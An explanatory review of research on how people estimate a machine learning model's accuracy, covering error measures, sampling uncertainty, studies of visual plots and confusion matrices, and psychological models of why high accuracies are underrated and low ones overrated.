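# How people estimate a model's accuracy, and how feedback changes their estimates

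## What people are asked to estimate, and how their error is measured

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns from examples to make predictions, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether a message is spam. People who use a model form an idea of how often it is right. They will ignore useful advice if they underestimate a good model, and let errors through if they overestimate a poor one. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of people working with machines) have tested how accurate these estimates are. They show participants a model's predictions, or describe the model to them, then ask how often it is right and compare the answer with the true figure. The results are hard to compare across studies because researchers use the same name for different things they ask people to estimate.

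### Accuracy and the error in an estimate

A model's accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed people 30 sentences in which shoppers described either a jacket or a laptop, each with a category label. In three versions of the experiment, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, so the accuracy was 22 out of 30, or 73%. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so it would still be 73% if all eight mistakes were jackets labelled as laptops, or if all eight were mistakes that no human would make.

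Human-factors researchers, who mostly study automated aids for operators, call the same quantity reliability. For instance, *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes judging reliability as judging the probability that the automation is correct.

Perceived accuracy is the accuracy a person believes a model has, given as a percentage or a count. Suppose 22 of a model's 30 labels are right (73%), and a participant thinks 20 are right (67%). The signed error is perceived accuracy minus true accuracy, here about −7 percentage points. The minus sign means the participant underrated the model. A second participant who says 24 has a signed error of about +7 points. The absolute error is the size of the gap regardless of direction, so it is about 7 points for both participants.

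Together, these two people have a mean signed error of zero, although neither was right. The same thing happens with real groups. In one of the versions with eight mistakes, 45 people gave estimates that averaged 73%, exactly the true figure. But the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, was 13 points. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of these people were more than 13 points off, and the typical error was around 10 points. Errors can also cancel across models. A person who overrates a weak model by ten points and underrates a strong one by ten has an average signed error of zero.

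Signed error is the right measure for checking whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy, and absolute error for deciding how far to rely on one person's estimate. The mean absolute error is never smaller than the size of the mean signed error, and the two are equal only when no two people err in opposite directions.

When a model's accuracy varies, people's estimates of it are of little use without the true figure for comparison. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had some participants review a system whose accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over three rounds, while others saw the reverse. Because an estimate of 80% would be exactly right in the second round but ten points off in the other two, they analysed the error of each estimate instead of the estimate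 itself.

### The predictions just seen, and the next one

Researchers can ask people what share of the predictions they just saw was correct, or how likely the next prediction is to be correct. The answers are not interchangeable, though studies often treat them as if they were.

Some studies ask people to estimate observed accuracy, meaning the share of correct predictions among those they have seen. Papenmeier and colleagues asked for a count out of 30: "In how many cases was the correct product category (LAPTOP / JACKET) displayed?" In *Does the Layout Really Matter?*, Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues (2021) showed participants a single picture containing 400 small images and asked them to estimate the accuracy on a slider from 0% to 100%. Anyone who could recognise the mistakes and kept a tally would get the exact answer.

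The researchers generally wanted people's impressions of a model's accuracy, not a tally. Grossmann and colleagues displayed a one-minute timer to discourage people from counting every image. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) told participants not to count, and made each round of their image task 30 pictures long partly so that nobody could remember the exact share the model got right.

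The second question appears in the experiments that Strickland and colleagues analysed, in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After every ship, the students answered the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" They too used a slider from 0 to 100, and it started at 50. This causes a small problem, because a response of 50 may be a student's estimate or may mean that the student never moved the slider. Strickland and colleagues dropped participants who left it at 50 more than half the time.

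Even a perfect tally does not settle this second question, partly because the model may change. In the ship experiments, the aid became better or worse at certain points without warning to the students, and old results were then little help in predicting how it would do on the next ship. Giving extra weight to the latest results would distort an answer to the first question but may be sensible for the second.

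Even when a model doesn't change, its accuracy over a short run of predictions can differ from its overall accuracy. In one condition, the aid classified 60% of the first 40 ships correctly. The ships came in blocks of eight, and the aid got four right in one block and five in each of the others. A student who answered 50% after watching the block with four would have been exactly right about that block but ten points below the aid's reliability.

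There is a formula for how large such misses should be. If a model is right with probability p, and a person sees n of its predictions, the observed share of correct ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to reporting the test scores of language models, gives the uncertainty of a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of answers that are correct and n is the number of answers. If a model is right 80% of the time and a person sees 30 of its predictions, the uncertainty is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 percentage points.

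If many people each saw a different random set of 30 predictions from this model and counted the correct ones without error, fewer than one in five would find exactly 24. About three quarters would find between 22 and 26 (73% to 87%), and the rest would find fewer or more, even though no one had misjudged anything. Halving the standard error takes four times as many predictions, so it shrinks slowly, from about 14 percentage points after 8 predictions to 7 after 30 and 2 after 400.

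The formula describes predictions drawn at random, but in many experiments the researchers fix the number of mistakes in advance. In the 2026 image task of Honeycutt and colleagues, every round had an accuracy of exactly 80%, so a perfect count of one round would have given the system's true accuracy. Participants had no way of knowing that the accuracy was fixed, so it would have been reasonable for them to hedge.

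The standard error also needs care with small samples. People often turn it into a range by assuming a bell curve, an assumption justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this for fewer than a few hundred data points. One alternative it describes, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact probability of each possible count and tends to be wide. For 24 correct predictions out of 30, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 92%. For 30 out of 30, the standard error formula gives zero, which would imply certainty, but the exact interval extends down to about 88%. Someone who sees 30 correct predictions and puts the chance of another at 95% has therefore made no obvious mistake, although 95% would be five points off as an answer to the first question.

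### Why estimates of a perfect model err downward

Nobody can answer more than 100%, so when a model makes no mistakes, every wrong estimate is too low. The mean signed error is then negative unless everyone answers 100%.

This holds even if people have no tendency to underrate anything. Suppose four people's estimates would miss by −10, −5, +5 and +10 points if the scale had no limits. For a model with an accuracy of 75%, they say 65, 70, 80 and 85, which averages 75. For a perfect model, they say 90, 95, 100 and 100, because the scale stops at 100, so their average is about 96. At a true accuracy of 95%, they already average just under 94. Strickland and colleagues account for the limit in their statistics by treating each answer as a draw from a bell curve cut off at both ends of the scale.

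A mean estimate below 100% for a perfect model is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. The size of the shortfall can be more informative. Papenmeier and colleagues tested two sets of labels that contained no mistakes, and the average estimates were 95% for one and 82% for the other. Both groups had the same 100% ceiling, so the ceiling cannot explain the 13-point difference.

### Ground truth, and three things called feedback

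To count correct predictions, researchers need the correct answers. These are the ground truth. For many collections of data, people known as annotators supply the answers by hand, and annotators disagree. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which leaves a single answer and hides the disagreement. Papenmeier and colleagues mention an image that an annotator might label "monastery" and a model "church". The prediction counts as a mistake, yet most viewers would probably accept it. Some of the gap between perceived and true accuracy can come from the ground truth in this way, with no misjudgement by the viewer. For their own experiment they used sentences whose writers had described a known product from the start. The answer was settled even for a sentence such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", which gives the reader no clue at all. (It was a laptop.)

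Participants often are not shown the ground truth. In Grossmann and colleagues' task, the border of each image showed only the predicted category, so people had to decide for themselves whether it fitted the image. The agreement rate is the share of predictions that a person judges to be right. It is certain to match the model's observed accuracy only if the person's own answers match the ground truth.

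In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues tried to make participants' judgements of correctness match the study's by choosing a task with little room for doubt, in which a system drew boxes around human faces. They told participants that a box containing any part of a face was correct. They excluded 4 of the 157 participants for recognising fewer than 75% of the correct results or fewer than 75% of the mistakes.

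Researchers use "feedback" both for information given to a person and for information the person gives. Outcome feedback is the first kind, in which the person learns whether a prediction was right or what the model's true accuracy was. The students in the ship experiments got it after every decision. Grossmann and colleagues gave it only once, in the tutorial. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares people who received outcome feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant to people who received none.

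Corrective feedback goes from the person to the model. Participants in both studies by Honeycutt and colleagues deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and some believed the system would learn from these corrections. The 2026 study also uses the term for simply marking each image "correct" or "incorrect", which gives an agreement rate but doesn't fix any errors.

A stated accuracy is a figure that the person is told. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI system had a historical accuracy of about 76%. A stated accuracy may be outdated or false, and it can contradict the observed accuracy.

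One experiment can give participants several kinds of information. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to tell blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, from other cells. They saw the true cell type after each answer and, at intervals, their chance of winning a bonus, which summarised their performance. The researchers then introduced an AI model with a stated accuracy of about 94%, and showed its predictions in place of the true answers. The true answers had given participants feedback only on their own skill. To judge the AI, they had its stated accuracy and whatever they could infer by comparing its predictions with their own judgement.

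### Perceived accuracy, trust and reliance

An estimate of accuracy is a belief about the model. According to Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, namely how far a person follows the model's predictions when deciding. A person may think a model is right 90% of the time and still overrule it, perhaps because they are more confident in their own judgement. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) found that people accepted more advice when they rated the aid above their own ability, and that perceived reliability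 and acceptance diverged after a period of low reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, by Raees and Papangelis (2026), reviews 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and argues that measures of trust do not show whether they do. Honeycutt and colleagues collected the percentage estimate separately from agreement with statements such as "The system performs reliably", which is the safer practice. But they also call the estimate an indirect measure of trust, which is an overstatement, because a lower estimate shows only that people think the model is right less often.

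## Estimating accuracy from a picture of many predictions

In visual interactive labelling, a person labels a few images by hand, trains a model on them, and then looks over its predictions for the rest to decide whether to label more. Nobody can calculate the model's accuracy at this stage, because most of the images have no ground truth yet. Grossmann and colleagues' 2021 experiment tested how well people can estimate accuracy by eye.

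### Looking for mistakes among 400 images

The participants were 72 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each judged six plots of 400 images, three of clothing and three of animals. Every image belonged to one of four categories. A shoe with the border colour for shirts, for example, was a mistake.

For both sets of images, the researchers wanted models that were right about 50%, 75% and 100% of the time. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the category of the labelled images most similar to it, and trained it on only 20 of the 400 images. A program chose the 20 one at a time, each time picking the image that brought the accuracy closest to the target. The resulting accuracies were close to the targets but didn't always match them. Grossmann and colleagues describe two of their example plots as over 90% correct, so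 the top level was probably slightly below 100%.

The mean signed errors, in percentage points, were:

| Target accuracy | Clothing | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.9 | +7.6 |
| 75% | −9.8 | −6.0 |
| 100% | −10.9 | −16.0 |

Workers' estimates rose with the true accuracy, and a statistical test confirmed that they differed across the three levels. Grossmann and colleagues conclude that people can estimate accuracy "fairly reliably", which is generous. If the models had hit their targets exactly, the average estimates for clothing would have been about 54%, 65% and 89%. Workers would have estimated the 25-point gap between the weak and middling models as 11 points, for both clothing and animals.

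Workers overestimated low accuracies and underestimated high ones. One possible explanation for this compression toward the middle is that people hedge when they are unsure. Estimates also can't exceed 100%, which explains some of the underestimation at the highest accuracy level. This limit can't explain much of the underestimation at the middle level, where the true accuracy was about 25 points below 100% and workers still guessed 6 to 10 points too low.

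Grossmann and colleagues also tested whether the more complex animal pictures made estimation harder. Workers took longer over them, but the mean signed error across all three levels was −4.8 points for animals and −5.8 for clothing, and the difference was not significant. They call the results comparable, but averaging over the three levels lets the +8 for weak models cancel half of the −16 for strong ones. The gap between the average estimates at the bottom and top levels was about 15 points smaller than the true gap for clothing and 24 points smaller for animals. Workers may well have compressed their estimates more for the animal pictures, and comparing overall averages could not have revealed this.

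For someone deciding whether to keep labelling, these errors mostly lead to extra work. Suppose the person plans to stop once the model reaches 90%. If the top-level errors apply, a model that is really at 95% would look like 84% on clothing or 79% on animals, so the person would keep labelling unnecessarily. A model at 50% would look like 54% or 58%, which is still far below 90%.

### What people can see in half a minute

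Workers spent an average of 32 seconds on a plot, about half the time the researchers had suggested. That is more than 12 images a second, so they cannot have checked each one. They had to zoom in and move around, which they did about 14 times per plot for clothing and 22 times for animals.

Workers who took longer made more accurate estimates. Across the 72 workers, the correlation between time spent and absolute error was −0.62, which is strong for a study of this kind. Quick workers looked closely at only a few images, while slow ones moved over large parts of the plot. Quick workers also tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of 0.45 between time spent and signed error. These correlations don't establish that an extra 20 seconds would help a quick worker, because the researchers did not assign anyone to look for longer, and conscientious people may be both slower and better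 at the task.

People can reasonably estimate accuracy from part of the plot. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen images from a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error of their estimate is about 6 points, but these errors average out over many people. Sampling error can therefore explain why individual estimates are off, but not why 72 people underestimated accuracy on clothing by an average of 10 points.

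Grossmann and colleagues suggest that workers may only need to zoom into any one part of the plot and estimate the share of mistakes there. That works only if mistakes are spread evenly. If a model gets every image right in three categories of 100 images each, and half right in a fourth category of 100, its accuracy is 87.5%, but someone who zooms in on the fourth category will see 50%. This error would be easy to make in a plot that puts similar images side by side.

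The screening of workers may have hidden some underrating. Halfway through, everyone judged a plot of 400 correctly labelled handwritten digits, and the researchers replaced anyone who put its accuracy below 80%. They meant this as an attention check, but it would also have excluded anyone who looked carefully and still underrated a perfect model by more than 20 points. The errors of −11 and −16 at the top level come from the people who passed, so an unscreened group might have underrated the best models by more.

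Grossmann and colleagues also report that people estimated accuracy better than cross-validation, the usual automatic method. Cross-validation sets aside some of the labelled items, trains the model on the rest, tests it on those set aside, and repeats this until every item has been used for testing. In this study there were only 20 labelled items, and the program had picked them to produce a particular accuracy, not at random. Even with a random selection of 20, the score would have a standard error of about 10 points at an accuracy of 75%.

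The workers beat a method that had almost no information. They could recognise a coat or a horse, which in effect gave them the correct answer for any image they looked at. That is an advantage at the start of a labelling project, and the researchers are right that people can help there. A harder comparison would be with a person who checks 50 random predictions and counts the correct ones. That person's estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points and no tendency to be low. The experiment did not include this comparison, and anyone who needs a figure would do better to count than to estimate from the plot.

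### Nine layouts and little difference between them

The experiment mainly tested whether the arrangement of the images matters. Designers of these plots work hard to place similar images together, and earlier studies had found that this grouping helps people label data.

The researchers made nine layouts of the images with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a flat plot. They varied how much useful information about the images UMAP received (high, medium or low) and how much it used the model's predicted categories to group them (fully, partly or not at all). The layouts ranged from an almost random scatter to tight clusters, one for each predicted category. Each worker saw only one kind of layout.

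Grouping by predicted category had almost no effect on error, explaining less than 1% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and it didn't make people faster. The amount of image information explained about 8% by the same measure. Mean signed errors were −6.3 points for low information, −7.7 for medium and −1.6 for high, but this effect was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.087).

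Grossmann and colleagues conclude that layout has "little to no influence", which is fair for grouping by predicted category but too strong for the rest. Each layout had only about eight people. If people's average errors vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of 5 points, so the study would usually miss a real difference of 5 points. The researchers acknowledge this risk. Pooling the layouts gives 24 people for each amount of image information, which is better but still not many for ruling out a difference of 5 or 6 points.

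Absolute error would be a better measure than signed error for choosing a layout. Most of the errors were negative, so a layout that led people to guess 5 points higher on every plot would improve the average signed error, but it would also make people overrate weak models even more. The −1.6 for the most informative layouts may mean that people judged better, or only that they guessed higher.

Grossmann and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the weak effect. A viewer can spot an odd colour in a cluster of dots at a glance, but has to look at each picture to see whether its border colour is wrong. A viewer who zooms in no longer sees the overall arrangement.

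Seventy-two percent of workers said they were confident in their answers, and 57% found the plots helpful, whatever the layout. The researchers take this to mean that people judged their own ability appropriately. That conclusion requires evidence that the confident workers were the accurate ones, which the overall percentage doesn't provide.

### Judging by how well the colours separate

In *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*, Yang, Tompkin and colleagues (2022) gave people a very different task with the same name. Their plots showed dots instead of pictures. Each dot's colour gave its true category instead of the predicted one, and the plots did not show the predictions.

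The plots were made from the last hidden layer of a neural network, a model that processes its input through a series of layers. This layer turns each input into a long list of numbers, which the network's final step uses to choose a category. The network is usually right when inputs from different categories get very different numbers, because the categories are then easy to separate, and it is often wrong when the numbers overlap.

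To get networks of varying accuracy, the researchers trained one on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and another on 10,000 short text problems. They saved a copy of each network after every pass through the training data, with later copies being more accurate than early ones. They then ran 5,000 test photographs or 1,000 test problems through each copy and recorded the output of the last hidden layer. They used t-SNE to reduce these outputs to two or three dimensions while keeping close neighbours together, so each test item became one dot. They knew each copy's exact accuracy on these items.

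The 32 participants had all taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related subject, or used machine learning in their research. By contrast, 31% of the workers in Grossmann and colleagues' study claimed above-average knowledge of machine learning. Participants first saw eight example plots covering four levels of accuracy. They could then look at each test plot for up to a minute, and estimated the model's accuracy from 0 to 100 after the plot disappeared. Each person did this 104 times in total, partly on an ordinary monitor and partly in a virtual reality headset. The researchers dropped eight trials that people had skipped or seemed to have skipped, which left 3,320 to analyse.

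The typical error depended on how the plot looked. The 95% interval for the absolute error was about 5 to 8 points in one of the better conditions and about 8 to 13 in one of the worse ones. These errors are respectable given that the plots showed no predictions, though the participants were trained and had just seen examples.

Being able to move the plot helped most. In half of the three-dimensional conditions, participants could turn the plot or move around it. This multiplied the error by about 0.87 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.94), so an error of 10 points would shrink to 8.7. Participants also took about 1.8 times as long. For most purposes the improvement isn't worth the extra time, although it might be for someone about to spend a week on the model.

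Some of this gain may only offset a problem with fixed three-dimensional plots, where the dots in front cover those behind. Nine participants complained of this. Going from two dimensions to three multiplied the error by about 1.11, although the interval (0.96 to 1.28) is consistent with no effect. Since 1.11 × 0.87 is about 0.97, a three-dimensional plot that people can turn may be hardly any better than a fixed flat one. The headset made no clear difference to the error.

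Twenty-one of the 32 participants said they made their estimates by looking at how much the colours mixed or overlapped, and 17 by looking at how well the categories separated. Twelve tried to judge what proportion of the points had a given colour, which was the closest anyone came to counting. Most used more than one of these methods, and half changed their methods between sessions.

These answers show how much this task differs from the one with clothing and animals. In that task, the plot shows the network's predictions and the viewer supplies the truth, so a patient viewer who knows animals well could work out the exact accuracy. Even a perfect observer could not do that here, because the plot shows the true categories and the viewer has to guess what the network predicted. A red dot in the middle of a blue cluster is probably a mistake, but the network may have classified it correctly.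 t-SNE also distorts distances, so categories that overlap on the plot may be easy for the network to tell apart.

The positions of the dots are also the viewer's only evidence of the network's mistakes, so Grossmann and colleagues' finding that arrangement hardly matters does not apply to plots like this.

It is unknown whether trained people also compress their estimates toward the middle, because Yang and colleagues report only absolute errors. Those errors are compatible with compression, a general tendency to guess low, or no bias. Neither experiment appears to have been repeated in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for compression in judgements of whole plots still comes only from the 72 crowd workers.

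### When some mistakes seem worse than others

Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed ten machine learning students and five engineers about how they weigh one mistake against another, a question neither experiment answers. The participants had first reviewed the predictions of three networks with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. The networks sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and airplane.

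Participants saw one photograph at a time, with one of three displays: only the network's top prediction, its top three in order, or those three with a bar for the probability of each. They reviewed ten predictions for every combination of network and display, and also classified each photograph themselves.

All 15 participants found the display with probabilities most helpful, and ten named the single prediction as least helpful. Several said they had counted mistakes or correct answers, and some compared the network's performance with their own. Many also cared about the kind of mistake. Mistaking a cat for a dog seemed less serious than mistaking it for an airplane, and one participant said that a complete mismatch made the system seem faulty.

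Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so people who discount mistakes they find understandable will overrate a model that makes mostly such mistakes and underrate one whose mistakes look absurd. The interviews suggest this but don't test it, because Heuer and Breiter report how people judged accuracy but not how close their estimates were.

The participants would have had trouble estimating accuracy closely in any case, because each display showed only ten predictions per network. For a network that is right 65% of the time, an estimate from ten predictions has a standard error of about 15 points, and the weakest network was only 14 points worse. One student remarked that the displays gave only a snapshot of the system's accuracy. Pooling all three displays would give 30 predictions per network, but the standard error would still be about 9 points.

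Heuer and Breiter propose that designers could shape a model's mistakes to signal how accurate it is, for example by using implausible mistakes as a warning. This is risky because a model trained to make only understandable mistakes would seem better without being right more often, making its accuracy harder for people to estimate. Showing people how many predictions were correct makes more sense.

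### Tables that contain the answer

A confusion matrix is a table of counts, with the true categories along one side and the predicted categories along the other. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 defendants as high risk, and 30 of them re-offend. It labels the other 50 as low risk, and 35 of them do not re-offend. The model is right about 30 + 35 = 65 defendants, so its accuracy is 65%. To work this out, the reader only has to add up the right cells and divide by the total, without recognising animals or judging how colours mix.

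Many people can't manage the first step. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) showed matrices of this kind to people without technical training, using real data from an American tool that predicts re-offending. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with the standard terms, such as "false positive". About half weren't sure which way to read the table.

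Next, 483 people each saw one of five displays and answered 11 questions. With the standard matrix, people got an average of 6.7 right. Replacing the technical terms with plain labels such as "re-offended" and "labeled high risk" raised this to 8.2, and raised the rating for ease of understanding from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. A flow chart with the same plain labels added another 0.7 correct answers. This gain is less certain, because it was barely statistically significant and the flow chart was the best of three alternative charts. The other two, a tree diagram and a bar chart, did not clearly improve results overall.

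None of the 11 questions asked for the overall accuracy, but four asked people to find a single count in the table. On average, people got 2.8 of the four right with the standard matrix and 3.6 with plain labels. Calculating accuracy requires all the counts, so many readers of the standard matrix would get a count wrong before doing any arithmetic. Others would probably calculate the wrong percentage. In the example above, 30 of the 50 people labelled high risk re-offended (60%), and the model labelled 30 of the 45 re-offenders as high risk (67%). Either figure is easy to mistake for the accuracy, which is 65%.

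Even people with technical training can misread displays of a model's errors. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, tested three displays on 18 people: six who worked in machine learning, six who worked in mathematics or medicine, and six who did neither. Ten of the 18, including some from every group, had trouble with the direction of errors, such as mixing up false positives and false negatives. All but one of the people who used the matrix made that mix-up. People without technical training also felt sure of wrong answers when they used the tables.

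One of the alternatives was a bar chart that the researchers designed themselves, which shows correct and incorrect predictions as stacked blocks in different colours. People made fewer mistakes with it on the harder questions. One of these questions was which classifier had the fewest errors across all categories, which is close to asking which model is the most accurate. The result is encouraging, but only six people used each display.

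The other alternative was the ROC curve, a standard chart in machine learning. It plots the share of true cases that a model catches against the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, across a range of settings. Nobody can work out a model's accuracy from this chart alone, because accuracy also depends on how common the true cases are, which the chart does not show. For example, if a model catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85% when half of all cases are true, but 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80% = 81% when only a tenth are. Some participants noticed that they were missing this kind of information, and others answered anyway.

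One participant, who installed and tested classifiers for a living, said clients only ask for the accuracy. The participant could not recall the formula for accuracy.

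## Why high accuracies are underrated and low ones overrated

People may underrate high accuracies and overrate low ones for several reasons. They may miss some mistakes and take some correct predictions for mistakes, they may misjudge proportions of any kind, they may hedge, or the scale may leave them more room to err toward the middle than toward the ends. The way to improve their estimates depends on the cause. Highlighting doubtful predictions would help someone who overlooks mistakes, but not someone who counts them correctly and then hedges.

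### Missed mistakes and false alarms

Suppose a viewer notices a share d of a model's mistakes and wrongly flags a share f of its correct predictions. If the model's accuracy is a, and the viewer reports exactly what they saw, their average estimate will be

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d).

The viewer's estimate is the share of predictions that are correct and accepted, plus the share that are mistakes the viewer misses. Suppose the viewer catches 80% of mistakes (d = 0.8) and wrongly rejects 10% of correct predictions (f = 0.1). These values are illustrative and not fitted to any experiment. For a model that is right half the time, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. It is 72.5% for a model that is right 75% of the time, and 90% for a perfect model.

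This viewer overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, even with no preference for middling answers. A weak model makes many mistakes that the viewer can miss, and a strong one makes many correct predictions that the viewer can flag by accident. These errors cancel out when a = (1 − d)/(1 − d + f), which is 67% here. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only d − f points to the estimate, so a 25-point gap between two models looks like 17.5 points. Someone who flagged predictions at random would have d = f and give every model the same estimate.

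Researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers have arrived at the same formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for models with accuracies below 75% and too low for models above that. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the raw score estimates how often the grader approves, not how often the model is right, so grading more answers won't remove the bias. If d and f are known, the formula can be rearranged to correct the estimate: a = (estimate − (1 − d))/(d − f). In the illustration, this turns 72.5% back into 75%. Researchers could correct people's estimates the same way if they first measured d and f on predictions with known answers.

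Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues compared three classifiers that were each 73% accurate, and people gave the highest estimates to the one whose mistakes fell on sentences that are impossible to classify. Readers can hardly notice such mistakes, so d is low. The average estimates of 95% and 82% for two sets of perfect labels would correspond to false alarm rates of 5% and 18%.

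The formula fits the clothing plots that Grossmann and colleagues used less well. The illustrative values of d and f nearly match the workers' average estimates at the bottom and top of the range (about 54% and 89%), but give 72.5% in the middle, where workers said 65%. If d and f are constant, estimates must rise in a straight line, but the workers' estimates rose by 11 points over the lower half of the range and 24 over the upper half. This doesn't rule out the formula, because the three models made different mistakes, and workers may have found some easier to spot than others.

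### How people judge proportions in general

Compression also appears in tasks where spotting is no problem. People overrate small shares and underrate large ones when they judge what proportion of dots are black or what proportion of letters in a list are "A". Psychologists often describe this with a curve that Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, credit to Zhang and Maloney (2012):

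logit(estimate) = γ·logit(true) + ln δ.

The logit of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The parameter γ sets how strongly estimates respond to the truth, compressing them if it is below 1 and exaggerating them if it is above 1. The parameter δ moves all estimates up if it is above 1 and down if it is below 1.

Suppose γ = 0.6 and δ = 1.2, again only as an illustration. A model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 0.6 gives 1.93, and multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 2.32, or an estimate of 70%. Similarly, 50% becomes 55%, 95% becomes 88%, and 99% becomes 95%. Estimates are right at 61%, and also at 0% and 100%, because the calculation leaves odds of zero and infinity unchanged. People should therefore estimate a perfect model's accuracy at 100%, whereas false alarms would lower their estimate.

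The curve fits some large collections of estimates well. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, reanalysed a poll in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the size of groups such as immigrants, Christians and the unemployed. For 95 of the 98 items, people overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones. The answers typically differed from the truth by 17 points (root mean square), but from the curve by only 6. In a second survey, in which 38,339 Europeans estimated the share of foreign-born people in their country, the typical differences were 9 points from the truth and 5 from the curve.

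Their main point was that fear and media coverage, which researchers had blamed for overestimates of immigration, may not be the cause. People in every country in the poll overestimated immigration, but in most countries their estimates were lower than the curve predicts for a group of that size. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. People made the same errors about how many Americans own a washing machine, a question unlikely to involve prejudice. Similarly, if people say 88% for a model that is right 95% of the time, they don't necessarily distrust machines.

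The curve's shape can differ between people even when one curve fits the averages well. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* (2021), 22 people reported relative frequencies from changing displays. Most showed compression, but a few showed the opposite, which corresponds to a γ above 1.

The answer scale may add some distortion. *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers* points out that placing 25 on a line from 0 to 100 means dividing the line into parts of 25 and 75, which is itself a proportion judgement. Sliders require the same judgement, unlike the count out of 30 that Papenmeier and colleagues asked for.

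Hollands and Dyre's cyclical power model (2000) attributes such errors to the reference points people use. *The Development of Symbolic and Non-Symbolic Number Line Estimations* describes how people who use only the two ends of a line estimate accurately near the midpoint, too high below it and too low above it. If they also use the midpoint, their estimates become accurate at 25 and 75 as well. Neither version fits the plots of clothing and animals, where workers' estimates were too high at 50% and too low at 75%.

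### Hedging when the evidence is thin

Compression can also be a sensible response to limited evidence. Suppose someone starts with a guess of 50% and gives it as much weight as ten predictions. After seeing 27 correct predictions out of 30, they would estimate (27 + 5)/(30 + 10) = 80%, although they saw 90%. After seeing 360 out of 400, they would estimate 89%. Such estimates are biased toward the starting guess, but over many models they can be closer to the truth than raw counts, because a model's accuracy in a small sample is often higher or lower than its true accuracy.

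Landy and colleagues interpret their curve this way. They replace ln δ with (1 − γ) ln δ, so that γ becomes the weight on the evidence and δ the odds of the prior guess. The illustrative curve above, with γ = 0.6, then describes a person who gives 60% of the weight to what they saw and 40% to a prior guess of 61%. The curve alone can't show whether that person misperceives the accuracy or is being reasonably cautious.

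A fixed distortion stays the same however much people see, while a cautious person should hedge less as evidence builds up. Their prior guess should also depend on experience. Tong and colleagues tested this with 26 people who judged the proportion of dots of one colour. Most displays had proportions near one of two values, equally far above and below 50%, and people's estimates were drawn toward those two values. This is a problem for any fixed curve and for the model in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020), which limits the range of the internal log-odds scale and pulls every estimate toward a single anchor.

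For demographic groups, 50% is a natural starting guess, because the shares of a group and its complement add up to 100%, but models have no equivalent. A person who expects commercial models to be about 85% accurate, and hedges toward that figure, should overrate a model that is right 75% of the time. The workers in Grossmann and colleagues' study underrated such models, so if they were hedging, it was toward a figure below 75%. They had seen equal numbers of weak, middling and strong models, but a guess based on those would have been about 75%, which is too high to explain the underrating.

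Workers who took longer made smaller errors. Hedging predicts this because those workers had more evidence. But people who look for longer probably also notice more mistakes, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

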